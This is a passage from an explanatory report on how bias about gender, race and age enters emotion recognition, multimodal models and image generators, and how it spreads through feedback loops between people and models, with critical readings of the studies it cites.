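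This assumption is doubtful for faces. If the few older women labelled angry in a web collection are mostly actors in film stills, a network trained to do well on them may still fail on older women in a shop. Fixing one shortcut also does little to fix others. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained a network's last layer to rely less on backgrounds, the network improved only slightly on drawings and other unusual renderings of the same objects, where the background was not the main problem.

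Chen and Joo's result is more encouraging because their correction carried over from web photographs to laboratory ones. However, levelling down could also have narrowed the gap they measured.

Separate cutoffs can also stop working when conditions change. If a new camera made every face in group B score 0.1 higher, the cutoff of 0.4 would let through everyone in that group who used to score above 0.3, and the error rates would no longer match. The developer could reset the cutoff in minutes, but only with a new sample of faces from that camera that includes each face's label and group.

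## Do large general-purpose models inherit less bias?

The remedies described so far are for developers who have trained a classifier on labelled examples and can change its data, training or cutoffs. Many developers now send photographs instead to a multimodal model, a general-purpose model that takes images, sound or video as well as text. These models have learned from a large part of the public web, mostly without anyone labelling the examples "happy" or "angry".

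A large general-purpose model could inherit less bias than a specialised classifier. Any one collection with a quirk, such as AffectNet with its surplus of happy women, would make up a tiny fraction of the model's training data, and developers usually train the model further on people's preferences, which discourages prejudiced answers. But the model could also inherit more bias, because the web contains stereotypes about race, gender and emotion that no collection of faces contains, and a large model has the capacity to learn them.

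Early evidence went against the idea that broader training data dilutes bias. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (2024) found that CLIP, which matches images with text, made social judgements about faces even though its training data also covered landscapes, animals and food. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (2024) compared several CLIP models and found that, on most attributes, those trained on the largest dataset had the most human-like biases. But CLIP was not trained on human preferences, so these studies could not test whether such training reduces bias.

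A general model can also make fewer mistakes than a specialised one and still spread them just as unequally between groups. In the test on tweets, GPT-4o mini wrongly detected anger far less often than the specialised classifier, but the ratio between its error rates for the two dialects was no better.

### How a model learns about emotions without emotion labels

In the first and longest stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next word of ordinary text. The loss is again $-\log p$, with the actual next word in place of the label. Suppose that in stories where a friend betrays a man, the next word describing him is "angry" in 50% of cases and "sad" in 30%, and that for women these figures are reversed. The model lowers its loss by matching these shares, so it learns to link gender with emotion. If a user later asks for the main emotion and the model gives the most likely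 one, it answers "angry" for every betrayed man and "sad" for every betrayed woman.

The same associations can affect answers about pictures. A multimodal model divides an image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and processes these lists in the same layers as words. Training on captioned pictures teaches it to connect a woman's face with words about women. What it learned from text about women can then influence its answers about a picture of a woman, even if no training picture had an emotion label.

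Developers next train the model on human preferences, a step they often call alignment. Raters compare two answers to a request, and training makes answers like the preferred one more probable. Raters will mark down an answer that calls women bad managers. But suppose 100 users each describe an equally qualified woman and man and ask who should run a management workshop, and the model names the man 80 times. Each answer looks reasonable by itself, so a rater who judges one request at a time can't see the bias, which shows only in the total.

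### Fair statements and biased choices

Psychologists distinguish explicit bias, which people express when asked directly about a group, from implicit bias, which shows in quick associations and everyday choices. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this distinction to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family, all since superseded. GPT-4 did very well on a standard test of explicit bias. When a question did not give enough information to choose between two people, it gave that as its answer 98% of the time.

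The researchers asked a model to write "white" or "black" next to each of 16 words. In their example, it put "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones. It also tended to suggest that Julia lead a workshop on weddings and Ben one on management. Across the eight models, 19 of 21 stereotypes appeared in the word associations. Larger models tended to have stronger associations, but the bias in the models' decisions did not depend on size.

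The word test probably overstates racial bias, because "black" also has unpleasant meanings unrelated to race, as in "a black mood". Bai and colleagues found weaker associations when they used African or Arab names, and none with Asian or Hispanic names. The decision test is stronger evidence of bias. GPT-4 more often recommended candidates with names typical of white people for higher-status jobs, and candidates with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arab names for lower-status ones.

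Two 2025 studies differ on whether preference training leaves implicit bias unchanged or makes it worse. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) followed two small Llama 3.2 models through this training. Explicit bias fell, almost to zero in the larger model, while implicit bias stayed about the same. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that implicit bias grew. When the context was ambiguous, the early layers represented race in models without alignment training but not in models with it. The researchers think this kept the safeguards against racial bias from activating.

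Researchers have reduced bias by strengthening the representation of race in certain layers of a general-purpose model, whereas adversarial training tries to weaken it. Both approaches make sense in their own setting. A classifier with one task may not need information about race, but a general-purpose model has learned rules about race that it can apply only if it detects that race is involved.

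Safeguards may also work better for some groups than others, according to earlier research cited in *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026). That paper extends such tests to less studied categories, including caste and region.

### Guessing the gender of a hidden worker

Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can look for associations that its answers don't reveal. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) did this in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*. They studied four small open models that newer versions have since replaced (two Qwen models, LLaVA 1.6 and InternVL2.5). They generated pictures of workers whose gender was impossible to see, for instance because they had no face.

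Three of the models almost always avoided mentioning gender when the researchers asked what the person was doing. When asked to guess the person's gender, the models usually answered "male", even for jobs held mostly by women.

| Occupation | Women's share of US workers | "Male" guesses, range across four models |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% |
| Florist | 66% | 82–88% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33–58% |
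| Hairdresser | 92% | 88–97% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72–97% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12–40% |

These guesses can't be defended as reflecting real differences between groups. If the pictures showed real American hairdressers, a model that answered "male" 90% of the time regardless of who was pictured would be right in only about 16% of cases.

To measure the association inside the models, Marin-Llobet and colleagues took the list of numbers for each image patch and found the 20 most similar words in a balanced list of male and female terms. A patch's score is the average over those words:

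$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is $+1$ for a female word and $-1$ for a male one. If 14 of the 20 are female, the score is $(14-6)/20 = 0.4$.

For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the image patches leaned female in the middle layers, but this signal collapsed towards the end of the network, while male signals did not weaken. A version of one Qwen model without the later training showed a milder collapse, so the later training strengthened the pattern but did not create it, at least in that model. The measure depends on a method for translating image patches into words, which the researchers had not checked against alternatives. However, adding a female direction to the middle layers changed a "male" guess to "female", while adding a random direction did not.

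When gender was clearly visible, the models reported it accurately. The default to "male" is a problem mainly for distant, obscured or blurred figures.

A developer can find such a signal without knowing where to remove it. In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the gender word in questions like "Is there a female nurse in the photo?" and measured how strongly each layer affected the answer. The language layers mattered most, perhaps unsurprisingly, since the change was in the wording. But when they intervened on six layers of one model to reduce its bias, the correlation between a layer's measured influence and the reduction in bias was only 0.33.

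### Race as a word and race as a face

*Seeing Race, Feeling Bias* (Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2025) directly tested multimodal models for emotion stereotypes. The researchers gave the models 2,100 short descriptions of emotional events, such as a former friend spreading rumours, and asked what the person's main emotion would be. Some questions named a race and gender, as in "a Black male", some came with a portrait, and some did both. The 400 portraits had neutral expressions and showed equal numbers of Asian, Black, Latin and white people. The models, Llama 3.2 Vision, Gemma 3, LLaVA and MiniCPM-V, are small (8 to 13 billion parameters) and no longer current. After the researchers discarded refusals and answers of more than one word, about 28.87 million answers remained.

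When race was given in words, the models attributed anger to Black people 39% more often than to Asian people. They attributed shame most often to Asian people and guilt most often to white people. They attributed anger more often to men and fear more often to women. They also attributed sadness more often to women, except among Black people. The racial differences were smaller when the models were given only a face. Comparing anger attributed to Black and Asian people, the chi-squared statistic, which grows with the difference between two counts, was 11,205 with words, 5,265 with words and a face, and 1,654 with a face alone.

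Of 48 comparisons between racial groups, Kamruzzaman and colleagues count 47 as statistically significant with words, 44 with both and 38 with faces. Samples this large make even small differences significant. The test with words also repeated each of eight descriptions 50 times to match the number of portraits. If the repeats had all given the same answer, the statistic would be 50 times too large. Even after dividing by 50, though, 31 of the 48 differences would remain significant, including all six for anger. (The published figures for disgust are identical with words and with faces, probably because of a copying error.)

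Faces had a smaller effect even though the models could usually recognise race. When asked, they correctly named the race of the person in the portrait 77% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers conclude that the models can infer race but largely refrain from using it unless the text mentions it. Alternatively, race may play little part in the model's processing until a question mentions it, which would fit the finding by Sun and colleagues. The text question "What would a Black male feel?" also invites a generalisation about Black men, whereas a portrait shows one particular man.

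Faces still had some effect. The models attributed anger more often to Black people with the darkest skin than to other Black people in the portraits. This comparison used only 16 pictures for each combination of skin tone and gender, so other differences between the faces may have contributed.

The four models also refused to answer about a million times, most often when shown a face without a label. All four refused most often when the person was Black. A company that used one of them to sort customer complaints would get fewer answers about its Black customers, even if the answers themselves were unbiased.

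### Emotional intensity on video

Models that do well on laboratory recordings may do less well on ordinary ones. Licht (2026), in *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs*, asked models to rate arousal, the intensity of a speaker's emotion, in videos of actors saying a simple sentence with different emotions and in videos of politicians in the Canadian House of Commons. The models included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash Preview from Google and several open Qwen models. They were recent in January 2026, but newer ones have since appeared.

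Licht averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, so a model that gave 60% to a rating of 3 and 40% to a rating of 4 scored 3.4. The best model's scores had a correlation of 0.715 with the average human rating for the actors, but the best correlation for the politicians in parliament was 0.456. Disagreement among the human raters lowers these correlations, and Licht corrects for it by dividing by the square root of the raters' reliability, which gives 0.83 and 0.50. After this correction, the model is about as good as human raters on the actors, but its scores account for only a quarter of the variation in how aroused the politicians seemed to people. Masking the background and removing noise did not reliably help.

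Licht then compared the errors for women and men. The table shows how much higher a model rated women than men, relative to the human ratings, on a 100-point scale.

| Model | Actors | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 Omni Thinking | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni | 4.9 | −3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| Qwen 3 Omni Instruct | 8.0 | 2.4 |

Nearly all the models rated women as more emotional relative to men than human raters did. The human raters had already rated the actresses about 5.5 points higher than the actors. If that gap reflects a stereotype rather than a difference in the performances, the models added to the stereotype.

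The evidence for these gaps is weaker than the paper's tests suggest. The tests compare 120 random resamples of the men's videos with 120 of the women's as if each resample were a new observation, so drawing more resamples would make almost any gap look significant. In a rough recalculation from the published effect sizes, the three largest gaps for actors are between 3.8 and 6.1 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. For politicians, the four gaps in the usual direction are between 1.5 and 1.8 standard errors, below the conventional threshold of about 2, and only Qwen 2.5 Omni's reversed gap exceeds it.

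### Character from a face

Newer models may be more likely to judge people by their looks. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, *PNAS Nexus*, August 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all since superseded. The study used computer-generated faces that earlier researchers had altered to look more or less competent or trustworthy to people. Such impressions have little or no basis in a person's character.

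The models received two versions of a face and had to choose the more competent person. In another experiment, they had to recommend one of the two to run a university, receive an investment or manage a pension. The table shows how often they chose the face that people tend to see as more competent. Choosing at random would give 50%.

| Model | Competence, all pairs | Competence, most similar pairs | Recommendations, all pairs | Recommendations, most similar pairs |
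|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 70.0% | 75.2% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 84.0% | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.7% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.0% | 78.5% | 89.4% | 69.5% |

GPT-4o also chose the less trustworthy-looking face 69% of the time when asked who was more likely to be a serial killer, a human trafficker or a fraudster. When shown rhesus monkeys, it judged the ones people had rated "nice" to be more trustworthy in 66% of trials. This result makes it unlikely that GPT-4o was simply repeating published ratings of the faces. Lehr and colleagues think it most likely learned the bias from text, where many writers describe people they trust or distrust, but they can't rule out that it learned from labelled pictures.

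The results are strong evidence that the models have learned these associations, but not that they would use them to decide real appointments. The models saw only the two faces, and the researchers had told them to rely on instinct if unsure. A face might matter much less if the models also had both candidates' full CVs. The rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5 may also partly reflect an improved ability to distinguish between images, since it was greatest among the pairs that were hardest to tell apart.

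It is also unclear whether the models are more biased than people. Lehr and colleagues estimate that people would choose the expected face about 63% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4o. But people disagree with one another about faces, while one model's repeated answers are much more alike. That uniformity, like the reused game results in the hiring records, could disadvantage the same candidate at several employers.

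Lehr and colleagues conclude from the study that alignment training works only in the areas it targets. They cite research in which GPT-4o linked men with male-dominated jobs but did not rate male candidates for those jobs more highly. Developers have worked hard to reduce gender bias in hiring, and apparently much less on bias based on facial features such as jaw shape. The two biases can overlap, however, because faces that people see as more competent also look more masculine.

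### Where the differences are small

Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, found much less bias than the other tests. They took 1,000 written descriptions of people in photographs, made versions that differed only in gender, and asked six language models to choose from 26 emotions. GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek and the very small TinyLlama showed no significant gender difference for any emotion. GPT-4o mini, Mistral and Llama 3.3 each showed a significant difference for one or two emotions, but not for anger, sadness or fear.

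The researchers conclude that most models are biased for at least one emotion, but their results do not support this. They ran 155 tests and found only four significant results, when about eight would be expected by chance alone. An unbiased model given 26 independent tests would fail at least one 74% of the time. The study could still have missed small effects. It compared only the total number of times each emotion appeared for men and women, so changes in opposite directions would have cancelled out.

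This study found much less bias than Kamruzzaman and colleagues did, partly because their millions of answers reveal differences that a thousand descriptions would not. The descriptions also said where the people were and what they were doing, so gender had less influence on the output, whereas a phrase like "a White male" gives a model little to go on but the stereotype.

Attempts to remove the remaining bias had mixed results. Telling Mistral to disregard gender bias made no clear difference. Showing it an example in which a man and a woman had the same emotions raised the number of significant differences from one to five. After Herbert and colleagues trained it on 100 descriptions, each in a male and a female version, none remained, though there had been only one to begin with.

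A test from October 2026 found a much more consistent pattern for race. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) told four small models (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron 3 Nano) to play a person of a given age, race and gender and rate that person's mood, anger, fear and other feelings about a news headline. The ratings for Black and white characters differed significantly in 84 comparisons, and in 82 of those the Black character's feelings were more negative.

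The models' tone changed greatly when they were told that a false headline was false. Without a character to play, Claude rated itself "confident" for 22% of the false headlines before it was told and 99.6% afterwards. The racial difference remained, and it also appeared for headlines unrelated to race. AlDahoul and colleagues measured how models imitate people, which is a different task from recognising emotion in a face. But a model that plays a Black character as unhappier than a white one, given the same news, has learned a link between race and emotion that could also affect how it reads an ambiguous face.

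## Do biased systems pass their bias on to people and later systems?

A biased system can pass its bias on to people, who may adjust their judgement to match its answers, and to later systems, which may be trained on its outputs. In AffectNet, for example, a network trained on the hand-labelled half of the data labelled the other half. If each person or system copied the one before exactly, the bias would stay the same size. It can also grow at each step, or shrink if better information enters along the way.

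### When a bias grows and when it dies out

Suppose annotators label men angry 5 percentage points more often than women with the same expressions. A model trained on these labels widens the gap by a fifth, to 6 points. The next model learns from a mixture of the first model's labels and new human ones, and so on. The gap in the training labels then changes from round to round as

$$b_{t+1} = h\,b_h + (1-h)\,a\,b_t$$

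where $b_t$ is the gap after $t$ rounds, $a$ is the factor by which each model multiplies it (here 1.2), $h$ is the share of new human labels and $b_h$ is the gap in those labels. The table shows the gap in percentage points.

| Round | No new human labels | Half new human labels, with the original 5-point gap | Half new human labels, with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
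| 2 | 7.2 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 12.4 | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 31.0 | 6.2 | 0.0 |

The gap keeps growing if $(1-h)a$ is greater than 1, which means the models widen it faster than the human labels dilute it. With these models, new human labels have to make up more than a sixth of the data to prevent this. The gap then disappears only if the new labels are unbiased. If they have the original bias, the gap settles slightly above its starting point.

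Whether a model widens the gap depends partly on how it chooses its answers. A model that always gives the most likely answer exaggerates a skew, as with the blurred faces described earlier. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) found that bias stays more stable over repeated rounds of training when a model gives each answer about as often as it appears in the training data.

They also proved a limit on the growth. If each round adds $m$ examples with human labels and $k$ with model labels, and a model's predictions never differ from its training data in bias by more than $\delta$, the total increase is at most

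$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

however many rounds follow. In the middle column above, $m$ equals $k$ and the models never add more than 1.25 points, so the limit is 2.5 points. The models' own predictions do settle at 7.5 points, 2.5 above the human labels. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, the bias stayed stable when a network classified small pictures of objects, but gender bias grew considerably on the imSitu photographs of people's activities. Their proof assumes that the people who supply new labels do not change.

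### People who learned a model's bias

Biased systems may pass their bias on to people. Glickman and Sharot (2024) reported experiments with 1,401 participants in which people became more biased after working with a biased model (*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, *Nature Human Behaviour*).

In the main experiment, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The faces were blends of a sad and a happy expression, so each array had a known right answer, and exactly half of the arrays were more sad. Participants answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. This bias was small, at 0.34 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$), and mostly came from the first block of trials.

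The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays. It called 65.3% of them more sad. When trained on the correct answers instead, the network was 96% accurate and almost unbiased. To find out why it had exaggerated the bias, they trained it on two other sets of labels that also favoured "more sad" by 3 points. The network's bias was 3 points when the labels were otherwise correct, but it called every array more sad when they were otherwise random. The participants' answers were between these extremes, with 63% correct. When labels are noisy, a network can learn little from the faces, so its best guess is often the more common answer.

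Another 50 people then judged 150 arrays alone and 300 with the network. When working with the network, they answered first, then saw its answer and could change theirs. Their first answers were "more sad" 49.9% of the time alone and 56.3% with the network. The figure reached 61.4% in the last block, about three-quarters of the way to the network's own rate.

For comparison, the researchers replaced the network with 50 people who had studied the first group's answers. They called 54.8% of new arrays more sad, which was not significantly more than the first group did. In two further versions, the researchers misinformed participants about whether the answers came from a person or an AI system. Each row of the table describes a separate group of 50.

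| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Increase in "more sad" answers | Effect size ($d$) | Answers changed after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 6.4 points | 0.84 | 32.7% |
| Network | Person | 3.9 points | 0.49 | 16.8% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 0.29 | 31.8% |
| People | Person | 0.9 points (not significant) | 0.10 | 11.3% |

Participants were much more willing to change an answer if they thought the other answer came from an AI system. But the human partners were also far less biased than the network, so participants had less bias to learn from them. The second row suggests that people would also pick up a bias from a person who was as biased as the network, though more slowly.

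Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but they did not train a second network on the last group's answers. Their experiment therefore shows that a bias can grow when it passes from people to a model and can then pass to other people, but not that it keeps growing over many rounds. The bias also applied to all the faces rather than to a particular group.

Another of their experiments did involve social groups. They asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. Before and after seeing these pictures for 1.5 seconds each, participants chose which of six faces, differing in race and gender, was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32.4% of the time before and 38.2% after. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the two changes was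 moderate ($d$ = 0.46), and the researchers do not know how long the effect lasts.

People can learn accuracy from a system in the same way. When 120 participants estimated what share of moving dots were going right, an algorithm that overstated the share by about 25 points raised their average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally large relative to how much people's results varied. *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer*, an earlier experiment, found that people formed a better impression of someone when emotion recognition software gave a falsely positive estimate of that person's emotions, and a worse impression when the estimate was falsely negative.

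### Describing and redrawing a face

Bias can also pass between systems without any training, when one model's output is another's input. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), Dogan, Weiss and colleagues had a LLaVA model describe, in up to 60 words, the emotion or activity of people in photographs, then had Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large draw a new picture from each description. They did this once per photograph because smaller tests showed little change after the first round.

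The descriptions mostly called the subject "the person" or "they", so the image generator had to supply a gender, an age and a race. When the happy faces from RAF-DB were redrawn, women's share of them rose from 59% to 92%. In PHASE, a collection that shows more of the scene, it rose from about 50% to 77%. The redrawn people were also younger. Asian people made up 16.4% of the happy faces in RAF-DB but 0.7% of the redrawn ones.

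Women's share of the angry faces in RAF-DB rose even more, from 34% to 84%, so the exchange did not strengthen the link between women and happiness. Cramér's V between gender and emotion, calculated from the published counts for happy and angry faces, fell from 0.19 to 0.13. The exchange therefore increased representational bias but not stereotypical bias. Dogan and colleagues connect the change with a stereotype of women as more emotional. However, women's share also rose among neutral faces, so the generator may draw women by default when given descriptions like these.

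The size of the change is uncertain because a LLaVA model, rather than human annotators, judged the gender, age and race of the people in the new pictures. The new pictures also lost some of the original emotion. The model recognised happiness in 83% to 85% of the original RAF-DB faces, depending on gender, but in only 47% to 53% of the redrawn ones.

### Angry faces made to order

A developer who lacks photographs of angry people might ask an image generator for them. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) asked four Western and four Chinese generators for portraits of a happy, sad, angry, surprised, disgusted or fearful person, and of a person with no emotion named. They collected 1,000 faces for each request from each generator, 56,000 in all, and used FairFace to estimate gender, race and age.

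Requesting happiness changed the mix of people least, and requesting anger changed it most. People aged 40 to 59 made up an average of 7.5% of the faces for requests that named no emotion and 53.8% for requests for anger. Requesting disgust raised the share of white faces from 49.0% to 81.4% and cut the share of Asian faces from 26.3% to 2.1%. Requests for each of the four negative emotions produced more men. This differs from the usual human stereotypes, which associate anger with men but sadness and fear with women.

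Unlike the redrawn faces, the faces from these generators could teach a classifier a strong link between a group and a label. In a training set with equal numbers of their neutral and angry faces, about 88% of the people aged 40 to 59 would be angry. A network trained on it could learn to treat middle age as evidence of anger, and networks trained on real photographs already tend to mistake older people's neutral faces for angry ones.

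The direction of such a bias is hard to predict. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew only 17% women when Wei and colleagues named no emotion, whereas a larger version of the same generator drew mostly women for Dogan and colleagues. But the generators mostly followed explicit requests. When the researchers specified gender, race and age to check FairFace, FairFace's estimates of gender almost always matched the request. A developer could therefore request the same mix of people for every emotion, although this would not guarantee realistic expressions.

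### Training on generated data

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tracked gender bias through five rounds of training. They trained a small language model on about 28,000 human-written biographies, had it write new ones, trained it on those, and repeated the process. After each round, they tested how well the model identified people's professions from real biographies and measured how much its success rate differed between men and women.

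When the model continued the opening words of real biographies, the inequality score rose from 13.2 to 19.4. When it wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the score rose to 18.8 in the second round but fell to 13.5 by the fifth. By then, the model's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 72% and its score on a general knowledge test had dropped to the level of guessing, so the lower inequality score was not a recovery. Starting each round from a fresh copy of the model gave final scores of 17.9 and 18.9. The first round of training on human-written biographies had already raised the score from 10.3 to 13.2, so generated text was not the only cause of inequality.

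Results for images are more mixed. Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, replaced between 20% and 100% of the real pictures in two training collections with pictures generated by Stable Diffusion. As the share of generated pictures grew, some differences between age groups widened and some between men and women narrowed, while half of the tests of an image-matching model showed no clear trend. The researchers suggest that the real pictures may already have been about as biased as the generated ones. They also suggest that the generator's blurred faces hid people's gender and age, which would no longer happen as generators improved. They tested only one round of replacement. *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) followed image classifiers over several rounds and found that the change in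 bias depended on the dataset, the classifier and the generator.

### Fresh human data

Most theory on repeated training concerns model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' outputs gradually represent the original data less accurately, especially its rare cases. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) describes a method that mixes fresh real data into every round, so the error stays bounded no matter how many rounds follow. In *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues prove how much human data is enough to prevent collapse and show that the required share differs from what earlier work implied. These results are good evidence that repeated training doesn't have to make errors grow without limit.

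Mixing human data with generated data may not remove all the harm. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) proves that, for a simple kind of model, a fixed share of generated data generally leaves an error that no amount of additional data removes. Another common proposal is to keep all the earlier data and add to it, but *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) finds that this can't improve performance from one round to the next. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recommends always keeping some human data, and limiting generated data to 10% for medical, legal and financial tasks.

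Fresh human data can keep a model close to human judgement, but it also preserves any bias in that judgement, as in the middle column of the first table. The data may also not be independent of earlier models. In Glickman and Sharot's main experiment, participants' judgements shifted even though they judged each array before seeing the network's answer. So hiding a model's answer until an annotator has labelled the face would not be enough to make the label independent if the annotator had already spent weeks working with the model.
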